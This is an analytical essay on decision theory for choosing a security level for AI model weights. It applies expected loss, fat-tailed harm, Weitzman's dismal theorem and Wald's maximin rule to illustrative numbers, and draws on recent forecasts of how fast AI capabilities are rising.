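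Track records help little with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which was better.

In a security decision, the objection applies more strongly to forecasts of harm than to forecasts of capability. A developer finds out soon after each training run how capable the model is, so people who forecast capability can build a track record. It rarely, if ever, finds out how much harm a theft would have caused. Narayanan and Kapoor also direct their argument at governments that impose burdens on others, and accept that such forecasts may help companies with their own decisions. But most of the harm from a theft of weights could fall on people outside the company, so weight security is partly a public matter.

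*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the deeper difficulty that nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. A loss table with three outcomes may omit the outcome that matters most, and no choice of probabilities for the listed outcomes can correct that. Savage thought it would be preposterous to use his theory outside a "small world", in which a person can think through the possibilities beforehand.

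Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that a developer cannot avoid assigning probabilities by declining to state them. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recalls Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's result that an opponent can combine a person's bets into a guaranteed loss unless the odds obey the laws of probability. Choosing a security level is also a bet. In the illustrative example, a developer that stays at SL3 acts as if the average harm were between 6.7 and 35. If it gives the serious model a probability of 9%, it acts as if the extreme one had a probability below about 4.3%. It is better to state that figure so that others can challenge it.

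Explicit numbers make disagreement easier to locate, because someone who distrusts the result can see which input to dispute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates that making a model as capable as Mythos Preview publicly available would cause $8.25 billion of harm from ransomware against smaller businesses, but only $0.06 billion from attacks on well-defended organisations through chains of unknown flaws. The second estimate depends on a probability of 0.01. If that probability were 0.17, this kind of attack alone would exceed the paper's $1 billion benchmark.

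But the Bayesian reply does not justify any particular probability. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) argues that choosing probabilities without information is arbitrary, and that admitting the lack of information can be more rational than pretending to have it. A developer that assigns a 1% probability to an extreme model only because the formula requires a number will choose SL3, while one that assigns 5% will choose SL4. Both are coherent, but neither may be able to justify its probability over the other's.

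However, the developer only needs to know whether the average harm is above or below a cut-off. If every forecast it considers reasonable falls on the same side, the differences between them don't affect the choice. If the forecasts fall on both sides, as 1% and 5% do here, the developer must either settle on one set of probabilities or use a rule that works with several.

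## Expected loss when the capability forecast has a fat tail

In the illustrative example, harm is capped at 500, so even the pessimistic forecast gives a moderate average. A real developer may not know the maximum harm. It may think that ever more dangerous models are possible at ever smaller probabilities, and the average harm then depends on how quickly those probabilities fall. If they fall slowly, harm has a fat tail, which can happen even when the capability forecast looks mild.

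### From capability to harm

Suppose the finished model will be at least as capable as some baseline model, and call the extra capability X. The developer expects a small improvement and thinks each further point of capability is half as likely to be reached as the one before, so a ten-point improvement has a probability of about one in a thousand. X then has an exponential distribution. The probability that X exceeds x is e^(−λx), where the rate λ determines how quickly large improvements become unlikely. The average of X is 1/λ, and extreme values barely affect it.

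Suppose also that harm grows exponentially with capability, at rate g, from a minimum of h₀ at the baseline:

H = h₀ × e^(gX)

The harm exceeds some amount h only if X exceeds ln(h/h₀)/g. Putting that value into the exponential distribution gives

P(H > h) = e^(−λ × ln(h/h₀)/g) = (h₀/h)^(λ/g)

This is a Pareto law, which economists use to describe the distribution of large fortunes. Its exponent, α = λ/g, is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. Harm ten times as large is a hundred times less likely if α is 2, but only ten times less likely if α is 1.

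When α is above 1, the average harm is α × h₀ / (α − 1). When α is 1 or below, the average is infinite, because harm grows at least as fast as the probability of exceeding it shrinks.

The table uses the minimum harm of 5 from the illustrative example and assumes that each further point of capability is half as likely as the last. The levels follow from the cut-offs of 6.7, 35 and 375.

| Harm multiplies per point by | Tail index α | Median harm | Chance of harm above 500 | Average harm | Level chosen |
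|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41 | 2 | 7.1 | 0.01% | 10 | SL3 |
| 1.88 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 0.63% | 55 | SL4 |
| 1.99 | 1.01 | 9.9 | 0.95% | 505 | SL5 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1% | Infinite | Undefined |

The last three rows describe nearly the same beliefs. Their medians differ by less than 1, and all three put the chance of harm above 500 at 1% or less. Yet the average rises from 55 to infinity when the developer guesses that each point multiplies harm by 2 instead of 1.88.

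A developer could not realistically collect enough data to tell which row is right. With n independent observations, the standard error of an estimated tail index α is about α/√n, so distinguishing an index of 1.1 from one of 1.01 with reasonable confidence would take more than 500 training runs. The developer would also have to know how much harm each model would have done if stolen.

The case for SL5 at an index of 1.01 also depends on very unlikely outcomes. About 88% of the average harm comes from models whose theft would do more than one million units of harm, and the chance of such a model is about 1 in 226,000. If a unit is $1 billion, each of these losses would be several times the world's annual output.

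When the average harm from theft is infinite, the expected-loss rule is no longer a sensible way to choose a security level. Every level leaves some chance of theft, so all levels tie with an infinite expected loss. The developer could instead compare each level with the next. Moving from SL4 to SL5 would then seem worthwhile, because it would prevent infinite expected harm for an extra cost of 30. But the same reasoning would require the developer to pay any finite price to reduce the probability of theft by one in a billion.

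### Capping the harm

Theft cannot do unlimited damage, so one remedy is to set a maximum harm, M. The next table excludes every outcome above M and scales up the remaining probabilities to add to one. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Tail index α | Average harm, M = 500 | Average harm, M = one million | Average harm, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.9 (SL3) | 10 (SL3) | 10 (SL3) |
| 1.1 | 20 (SL3) | 39 (SL4) | 55 (SL4) |
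| 1.01 | 23 (SL3) | 58 (SL4) | 505 (SL5) |
| 1 | 23 (SL3) | 61 (SL4) | Infinite |
| 0.5 | 50 (SL4) | 2,236 (SL5) | Infinite |

The cap's effect depends on the tail index. At an index of 2, the cap hardly matters. At an index of 1, the average harm is close to 5 × ln(M/5), which grows so slowly that the cap M would have to be about 2 × 10³³ before SL5 became the best level. Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each gives a cap of eight million units of $1 billion. The average harm is then about 71 units, and SL4 is still the best level.

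At a tail index of 0.5, the average loss is the square root of 5M. It reaches the SL5 cut-off of 375 when M is 28,125. In the same unit, that is about $28 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's annual output. Two developers who agree on this tail but disagree on whether the worst theft would cost $10 trillion or $50 trillion should therefore choose different levels.

The developer should first ask whether harm grows faster with capability than the probability of reaching that capability falls. If harm grows much more slowly, the developer can ignore arguments about the largest possible catastrophe, but if it grows much faster, the choice of security level depends largely on them.

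The result also depends on how the developer applies the cap. If it counts each outcome above M as a harm of exactly M instead of dropping it, the average harm at an index of 1 is 28 for a cap of 500 and 66 for a cap of one million. At an index of 0.5, the average is roughly twice what it would be if those outcomes were dropped, and SL5 becomes the best level at a cap of 7,220.

In the second method, the developer tests checkpoints and pauses the run when the model reaches a set capability. A run that would have gone further stops at that limit, so the developer chooses the cap. If the index is 1 and the developer pauses at a harm of 500, the average harm is 28 and SL3 is enough until better protection is ready. This works only if the tests measure capability correctly and in time.

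### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A developer might hope to avoid fat tails by forecasting capability with a bell curve, whose tails are even thinner than an exponential distribution's. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed why that may fail. The argument concerns how much a society should give up today to protect itself against a future disaster:

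1. Future consumption is C, measured against consumption of 1 today. Its logarithm, Y, is uncertain, and a disaster means a very negative Y.
2. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Weitzman sets its value at C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, the extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with one hundredth.
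3. The value today of one guaranteed unit in the future is therefore β times the average of C^(−η), which equals β times the average of e^(−ηY). The factor β discounts the future.
4. If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, that average is e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2), which is finite.
5. In practice, nobody knows σ. Forecasters estimate it from n past observations, and several values fit the data. Averaging over those values turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution, whose tails fall much more slowly.
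6. As Y becomes more negative, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, while the probability of such a Y falls only as a power of its size. The average is infinite, however large n is.

To avoid an infinite result, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption and linked it to the value people place on their lives. Under the dismal theorem, the value in step 3 grows without limit as that minimum approaches zero. More data narrows the middle of the forecast, but Weitzman emphasised that the tail stays fat even after Bayesian learning.

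The same steps apply to weight security if capability replaces the logarithm of consumption and harm replaces the value of the extra unit. A developer that fits a trend to past models has to estimate how far a new model might land from it. If the developer accounts for its uncertainty about this spread, its forecast changes from a bell curve to a t-distribution. The average of e^(gX) is then infinite for every positive growth rate g, whereas with an exponential forecast it is finite if harm grows slowly enough.

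The effect is large when the series is short. Anthropic has fitted a capability trend to eight models, which leaves six degrees of freedom for a straight line. A result at least four standard errors above the forecast has a probability of about 1 in 32,000 under a normal distribution, but about 1 in 280 under the corresponding t-distribution.

### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts select distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations. It requires both a sufficiently fat tail and preferences under which the harm from each further loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

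The second condition is hard to accept as an account of anyone's values. Taken literally, it requires a society to give up almost everything to reduce an arbitrarily small chance of ruin. People accept small risks of death for small gains, as when they cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which implies that they treat even death as a finite loss.

If the worst possible result has a finite badness B, the expected badness cannot exceed B, and an outcome with probability q adds at most q × B. Whatever the shape of the tail, this limit rules out the infinite expected losses that make minimising expected loss fail. A developer that relies on Savage's axioms to justify minimising expected loss has a further reason to accept such a limit, because the axioms imply one when they are extended to options with infinitely many possible results.

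Other critics doubt that the curve in step 2 applies to catastrophes, because economists fit it to choices about ordinary gains and losses of income. In a catastrophe many people die, and the value of an extra unit of consumption to a very poor survivor is a weak measure of how bad those deaths are. A developer would have to value the deaths directly, and so would again have to decide where to set M.

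Weitzman replied in a 2009 paper, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, and again in 2011. Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular mathematical form. The basic idea still applies when the expected loss is finite. An analyst can always make it finite by bounding the losses or cutting off the distribution, but the answer may then depend heavily on a bound that nobody can justify.

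For weight security, Nordhaus's position is the better guide at a tail index of 2, because any reasonable cap gives SL3. Weitzman's is better at an index of 0.5, because raising the cap from 500 to one million changes the choice from SL4 to SL5, and a developer has little basis for choosing between the two caps. The theorem shows that a finite expected loss can result from an unexamined limit, but it doesn't prove that developers should adopt SL5. A developer that reports a finite expected loss should also report the cap it used.

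### Whether security works in the tail

A security level helps only by making theft less likely. It does not change how dangerous a model is, whereas climate policy reduces the chance of extreme warming itself. A fat tail therefore favours a higher level only if that level makes theft of an extremely capable model less likely.

If more dangerous models attract more capable thieves, the reduction in the probability of theft from a higher security level, Δp(s), depends on the capability outcome s, as does the harm from theft, H(s). The expected harm that the higher level prevents is then the average of Δp(s) × H(s) over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A huge H(s) adds little to this average if Δp(s) is close to zero.

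Take a tail index of 1, for which the average harm is infinite, and suppose that a state will pursue any model with a harm above 500 and is equally likely to succeed at every level. Only harms up to 500 now affect the choice, and they contribute about 23 to the average:

- Moving from SL2 to SL3 prevents 0.30 × 23 = 6.9 of expected harm for an extra cost of 2, so it is worthwhile.
- Moving from SL3 to SL4 prevents 4.6 for an extra cost of 7.
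- Moving from SL4 to SL5 prevents 1.8 for an extra cost of 30.

The developer should choose SL3, even though the average harm is infinite (all these numbers are illustrative). Its expected loss is infinite at every security level, and its choice of level cannot affect most of that loss.

Protection may also weaken gradually as the harm grows. Suppose that moving from SL4 to SL5 lowers the probability of theft by 8 percentage points when the harm is 5, by 0.8 points when it is 500 and by 0.08 points when it is 50,000. The reduction is then inversely proportional to the square root of the harm. With the same tail index of 1, SL5 would prevent 0.8 of harm on average, far less than the 30 it costs.

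A different pattern would strongly favour SL5. If extreme models attract only top-priority state operations, SL4 might give almost no protection in the tail while SL5 still gave some. A developer worried about the tail should then skip SL4 and either pay for SL5 or choose a cheaper level. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anything can seriously hinder a determined state, and which pattern is right depends on the answer.

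Developers and governments could therefore learn more from testing SL5 designs against the strongest available attackers than from refining estimates of the largest possible harm. If SL5 makes no difference to such attackers, other measures may be worth more, such as not training the model, delaying it until protection improves, or preparing society for a theft.

### How accurate capability forecasts have been

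The tail index depends partly on how often models turn out far more capable than expected. If progress merely follows a faster trend than forecasters assumed, their errors should mostly go in one direction and shrink once they correct the slope. In a fat-tailed process, most errors are small but a few are enormous, and correcting the slope doesn't shrink them.

Forecasts for 2025 overestimated the speed of AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonably good arguments for very rapid progress that year, which might have meant models that could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, calls this measure the time horizon. By August, no model had reached eight hours. The time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025,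 compared with 210 days historically. Greenblatt saw no very large jumps, even though developers had completed several much bigger training runs.

In 2026 the errors were in the opposite direction. In January, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours (20th percentile 15 hours, 80th percentile 40 hours). By early March, Cotra already considered this forecast much too conservative. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after the previous leader.

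That estimate is a weak basis for judging the tail because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new model could have been barely better than the old one or more than ten times better. METR had few very long tasks to test it on, and the model could already do most of the others. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. A benchmark that models have nearly solved cannot measure an extreme improvement, so the record may omit results that would show a fat tail.

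The most detailed evidence about pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

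The public evidence for this is Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

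METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Many forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. If AI caused 80% of a rise in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. *METR Time Horizons* had offered a guess that AI would speed up companies' internal research about twofold once models reached six-month time horizons, in early 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*,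 called the acceleration very unexpected and calculated that it was five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario, which critics had regarded as an aggressive forecast. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was also surprised by the size of the speed-up.

All four forecasts look too low because of the same METR estimate, so they count as one surprise about one company, not four independent failures. Mowshowitz, the commentator who writes thezvi, was not surprised by the result and pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic itself had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

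Anthropic's assessment may have lagged too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer that relies on its own tests to decide when to raise security could make a similar error.

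Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research in October, although AI was automating parts of the work with humans still involved. However, DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that in November Google DeepMind's new chief attributed Gemini's recent gains to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. The article also says that the research firm SemiAnalysis declared in August that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory.

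### A faster trend or a fat tail

The evidence supports a faster trend at Anthropic, but it doesn't establish a fat tail. Anthropic's index grew faster for a year, and including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. One model that happened to score well would not produce that pattern. It is uncertain whether the trend is also faster at other developers.

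A single model can land well above the trend. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only one point above the same trend. A five-month lead is consistent with both thin and fat tails.

Standard tests for acceleration don't show how fat the tail is either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares seven trend shapes, including a straight line, a line with a break and an exponential curve. These shapes describe the middle of the forecast. To estimate the tail, a forecaster would have to study how far individual models depart from the best-fitting curve, and would need many more models than exist.

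Faster progress alone can justify a higher default level. Take the illustrative Pareto forecast with an index of 2 and an average harm of 10, under which SL3 is the best level. Suppose progress runs at twice the expected speed, so a model due in a year arrives with two years' worth of improvement. If harm doubles with every six months of progress at the old pace, every harm in the forecast quadruples. The average rises to 40 and SL4 becomes the best level, even though the index is still 2. The average would have to rise 37.5-fold to justify SL5.

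AI's contribution to AI research is a reason to expect a fatter tail in future. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are about equally important, labour's contribution must grow by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

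If better models keep increasing research labour, growth could compound. Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year. For Davidson, the key question is whether the feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating when compute stays fixed. Progress slows if each round of improvement makes the next one harder by more than it adds to the research effort; otherwise, it accelerates.

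Uncertainty about that loop can produce a fat tail even without a history of large jumps. If capability grows exponentially over the coming year and the developer's forecast of the growth rate is a bell curve, capability follows a lognormal distribution. If harm also grows exponentially with capability, average harm is infinite for any positive g. Real limits on compute, time and damage would make it finite, but the result would again depend on where the developer set those limits.

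Past errors justify moving the centre of a capability forecast upwards and widening it, but a developer cannot use them to determine whether the forecast's tail index is 2 or 0.5. If SL5 would protect an extreme model, that difference can change the best level from SL3 to SL5. A developer that cannot defend either figure may prefer a rule based on the worst outcome, which needs no probabilities.

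## Wald's maximin rule

Under the maximin rule, only the largest loss at each security level matters, and the developer chooses the level where it is smallest. In the illustrative example, an extreme model is the worst outcome at every level:

| Level | Largest loss (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| SL2 | 301 |
| SL3 | 153 |
| SL4 | 60 |
| SL5 | **50** |

The rule picks SL5, a higher level than the expected-loss rule gave under either the optimistic or the pessimistic forecast.

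### Payoffs and losses

Abraham Wald proposed the rule in 1939 for statisticians who must act on data without knowing which probability distribution produced them. He argued that it "seems reasonable" to make the maximum risk as small as possible if the statistician declines to assume probabilities in advance (quoted in Giocoli, 2011, *From Wald to Savage*). Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, treated the problem as a game against Nature, and Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved that a solution exists under weak conditions. He set out the full theory in a 1950 book.

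"Risk" in that theory is the average loss from a decision, given the true distribution, plus the cost of the experiments. The loss formula for weight security has the same structure. With the capability outcome *s* in place of the unknown distribution, the rule is to choose the level *a* that gives

min over a of [ max over s of L(a, s) ]

When applied to losses, Wald's rule is a minimax rule because it minimises the maximum loss. The name "maximin" comes from tables of payoffs, where larger numbers are better and the rule maximises the minimum. The two versions always agree if each payoff is a loss with a minus sign. SL5's worst payoff is −50 and SL4's is −60, so SL5 has the highest minimum payoff and the lowest maximum loss.

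They can disagree if the payoffs also include gains or losses unrelated to security. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an ordinary model would be a commercial failure and cost the company 60 at every security level. The largest loss is then 70.5 at SL4 and 100.1 at SL5, so the rule picks SL4, although neither the danger nor the protection has changed. Cordone's lecture notes, *Decision Methods and Models* (2024), list this as a general weakness of worst-case rules. The expected-loss rule doesn't have it, because a loss common to every level cancels out. Wald largely avoided the problem by counting a correct decision as a loss of zero.

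Every loss in the example rises with harm, so the worst outcome at any security level is the largest harm on the list. Maximin therefore gives the same answer as the expected-loss rule with a probability of one on the extreme model. The same cut-offs apply, so the rule picks SL4 if the largest harm the developer considers possible is between 35 and 375, and SL5 if it is above 375. This is a case of a more general result Wald found, that under fairly broad conditions a minimax solution also minimizes expected loss for some assignment of probabilities.

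### Opponents and chance

Worst-case reasoning works best against an opponent. In a zero-sum game, where one player gains exactly what the other loses, an opponent who sees the developer's choice will respond in the most damaging way available, so the developer should expect the worst case. If both sides choose at the same time, a player may need to choose at random, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the best random choice limits the average loss whatever the opponent does. Randomising would not help in the example, because SL5 is the best reply to an extreme model and an extreme model is the worst case at SL5.

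Nature is not an opponent trying to increase the developer's losses. Wald conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. The economist Kenneth Arrow disagreed in 1951, using an example that Sniedovich reproduces in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*. One action yields either 100 or nothing, and another yields 1 in both cases, so maximin selects the second. Arrow added that no number of observations would change this choice.

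That is awkward for a default level, which is meant to be revised in light of evidence about the finished model. If tests showed that an extreme model was a thousand times less likely than first estimated, the default would still be SL5. The rule would lower it only if the tests ruled out every harm above 375.

Uncertainty about a model's capability needs different treatment from uncertainty about how a thief will attack. Training determines capability, and nobody chooses the result to hurt the developer. A thief, however, chooses the route, timing and effort of an attack, often after studying the defences. If one route into a system works 10% of the time and another 2%, a well-informed thief will take the first, so the developer should plan for a 10% chance of a break-in rather than the average. The developer can assume the worst about the thief's method and still average over capability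 outcomes.

A developer that is pessimistic about the method should still not assume that the theft succeeds. If it assumed success, the largest loss at each level would be the full harm of 500 plus the cost of the level, or 501, 503, 510 and 540. The rule would then pick SL2, the cheapest level.

Few thieves want to do as much damage as possible. A criminal group wants money, and a state may want the model for its own use. Suppose a thief values the weights at 50, an attempt costs 8, and the example's theft probabilities are the chances that the attempt succeeds. At SL3 the thief expects to gain 0.30 × 50 = 15, so it attacks. At SL4 it expects to gain only 5, so it doesn't attack, and the developer loses only the 10 it spent on security. A developer that assumed the thief wanted to do as much damage as possible would put SL4's largest loss at 60 and spend 40 on SL5 instead.

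This mistake is expensive but safe, because SL5 limits the average loss to 50 whatever the thief wants. It is a mistake only when the thief values the weights so little. A state that valued an extreme model at more than 80 would attack at SL4, and one that valued it at more than 400 would attack even at SL5 (all numbers are illustrative).

### Which outcomes to admit

Maximin does not depend on the forecast's tail index, but it depends far more than the expected-loss rule on the cap, M. With a tail index of 1, the expected-loss rule selects SL5 only once M reaches about 2 × 10³³, whereas maximin selects SL5 for any M above 375. Without a cap, the largest loss is infinite at every security level, so maximin cannot rank the levels.

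A small change in the worst admitted harm can also change the choice, so two developers with almost identical views about the worst theft could end up with very different security. If the worst admitted harm is 370, the largest loss is 47 at SL4 and 47.4 at SL5, so the developer chooses SL4. If it is 380, the largest losses are 48 and 47.6, so the developer spends another 30 on SL5.

If the cap on harm is high enough, the maximin choice is not to train the model at all, even with SL5 available. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the developer would lose 100 by abandoning the training run. Once the worst admitted harm exceeds 3,000, SL5's largest loss is above 100, so the maximin choice is to abandon the run. There may be good reasons for that choice, but under maximin it depends on a single entry in the table.

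Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, make the same point about decision rules in general. They show that the chosen action can change markedly with the list of possible outcomes, even when everything else is fixed. They warn against leaving outcomes out because of unfounded beliefs, and against making the list so long that it ignores credible information. They admit that telling people to use a "realistic" list leaves it vague what counts as realistic. For weight security, somebody has to decide whether a harm above 375 is realistic, which is hard without some judgement of how likely it is.

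### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He was replying to the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people who did not know their place in society would use the rule to choose principles of justice. Harsanyi describes a choice between two jobs. One is dull, badly paid and in New York, where you live. The other is excellent but in Chicago, and taking it means catching a plane, which might crash. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, and dying in a crash is worse than having a bad job, so the rule requires you to stay in New York however unlikely the crash and however good the Chicago job.

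Harsanyi thought the problem was that maximin ignores probability. A very unlikely event should matter less as it becomes less likely, but maximin gives it full weight as long as it is possible. In the example, the loss under SL5 is 10 lower than under SL4 if the model is extreme, but 22 higher if it is serious and 29.6 higher if it is ordinary. Maximin ranks SL5 above SL4 even if the chance of an extreme model is one in a billion.

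Sniedovich gives a similar case, with five levels of protection for a public facility against natural disasters. The second-highest level costs $6 million in total in four of the five scenarios and $13 million in the fifth. The highest level costs $12 million in all five. Maximin selects the highest level, which costs $1 million less than the second-highest in the fifth scenario and $6 million more in each of the others.

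Defenders of maximin can answer that airline passengers know crashes are rare, whereas the rule is for people who have no credible probabilities. Harsanyi responded that following maximin amounts to giving the worst case a probability of one, or nearly one, which is harder to justify than most guesses. This seems right for the example, since a developer may not know whether the chance of an extreme model is 1% or 10% but still be confident that it is far below the roughly 73% at which the expected-loss rule switched to SL5. Not knowing the exact figure is therefore a reason to consider SL4 but a poor reason to choose SL5.

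Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only where its choice does as well, or almost as well, by expected utility.

### When the protection may not work

Maximin also gives odd results when the developer's choice hardly affects the worst case. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a state would steal an extreme model with a probability of 0.90 at every level. The largest losses are then 451, 453, 460 and 490, and the rule picks SL2. Compared with SL4, SL2 reduces the loss by 9 if the model is extreme but increases it by 41 if the model is serious, because SL4 would have prevented most thefts of a serious model. The choice depends only on the worst case, even though that is the only case in which security is useless. Savage's minimax-regret rule removes most of this problem.

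A less drastic doubt about SL5 is enough to change the choice. Nobody has shown that a finished SL5 facility can keep out a determined state. If the developer thinks the theft probability at SL5 could be as high as 0.10 rather than 0.02, SL5's largest loss is 40 + 0.10 × 500 = 90. SL4's largest loss is 60, so the rule selects SL4. The break-even probability is still 0.04. All these numbers are illustrative.

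So a developer that always assumes the worst need not choose the strongest security. Pessimism about the model's danger favors a higher security level, but pessimism about SL5's effectiveness or cost favors a lower one. For example, if delays could raise the cost of SL5 from 40 to more than 50, SL4 would again have the smaller maximum loss.

This argument is fair only if the developer is equally suspicious of SL4. If SL4's theft probability could be 0.20 instead of 0.10, its largest loss is 110, and maximin again chooses SL5, whose largest loss is 90. For an extreme model, maximin chooses SL5 whenever it lowers the worst plausible theft probability by more than 30 / 500, or 6 percentage points. The developer therefore needs to test both designs against the same attackers. An adversary will look for flaws in an untested design but does not create them, so it is reasonable to assume that a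 thief will find any serious flaw that exists.

### Compromises with the worst case

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 to look at the best case as well. The developer chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives each level the score

w × largest loss + (1 − w) × smallest loss

and picks the level with the lowest score. A weight of 1 gives maximin and a weight of 0 gives pure optimism. The table shows which weights lead to each level.

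| Level | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Score at w = 0.5 | Chosen when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 4 | 301 | 152.5 | Below 0.003 |
| SL3 | 4.5 | 153 | 78.8 | 0.003 to 0.06 |
| SL4 | 10.5 | 60 | **35.3** | 0.06 to 0.75 |
| SL5 | 40.1 | 50 | 45.1 | Above 0.75 |

Cordone suggests finding the weight from two options that the person considers equally good. To use illustrative numbers, if a developer is indifferent between a certain loss of 20 and a project that could lose anything from 0 to 50, its weight is 20 / 50 = 0.4, which gives SL4.

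The wide range for SL4 is less reassuring than it looks. Every level does best with an ordinary model and worst with an extreme one, so the weight works like a probability when those are the only two possible outcomes. A weight of 0.75 gives the same scores as a 75% chance of an extreme model and a 25% chance of an ordinary one. Hurwicz's rule also ignores everything in between, so every score in the table would stay the same whether the serious model did 20 units of harm or 400.

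Hodges and Lehmann's 1952 proposal, which Sniedovich quotes, makes better use of what a developer knows than maximin does. The developer limits how far the largest loss may exceed the maximin figure, then chooses the option within that limit with the lowest expected loss under a best-guess forecast. The limit caps the loss even if the forecast is badly wrong. In the example, the maximin figure is 50. If the developer allows an excess of 10, SL4 qualifies, and it has a lower expected loss than SL5 under both the optimistic and the pessimistic forecast. SL3 qualifies only if the developer allows an excess of at least 103.

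### Defences of maximin

By 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". Engineers and economists kept using the rule, often for a more modest purpose. Sniedovich reports that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent imagine a malevolent Nature to find out how badly a policy could perform, and so how fragile it is. He objects that such bounds do not settle which policy is best. They can still inform the choice. In an illustrative example, moving from SL3 to SL4 lowers the largest loss by 93 and costs 7 more, while moving from SL4 to SL5 lowers it by 10 and costs 30 more. A developer can see from these figures that SL3 leaves it badly exposed, without committing itself to SL5.

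Savage had earlier defended the rule for groups. According to Giocoli, Savage thought an individual always has some beliefs to calculate with, but minimax becomes indispensable when a group has to decide. A company's board, its security staff and a government may disagree about the chance of an extreme model. They could apply the rule without settling that disagreement, but they would still have to agree on the worst outcome to include, which may be no easier.

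The most careful defence limits the rule to particular circumstances. Gardiner (2006), in *A core precautionary principle*, builds on conditions that Rawls had set for using maximin. The principle applies when:

- the decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities, or good reason to discount what they have;
- they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
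- the other options could lead to unacceptable results;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic.

Under these conditions, maximin does not apply to the Chicago example, because the passenger has good information about air safety and cares a great deal about the better job. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the principle captures people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a collection of practices from navigation captures them better.

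The choice of a default level only partly meets the conditions. Probabilities of harm are unreliable enough to satisfy the first, although forecasts of capability have a short track record. The second is the hardest for a company to meet, because it would have to care little whether it lost 10.5 or 40.1 on an ordinary model, even though much of the difference is research time that competitors would use to overtake it. A government that regarded the same sum as a small part of its defence budget could meet this condition more easily.

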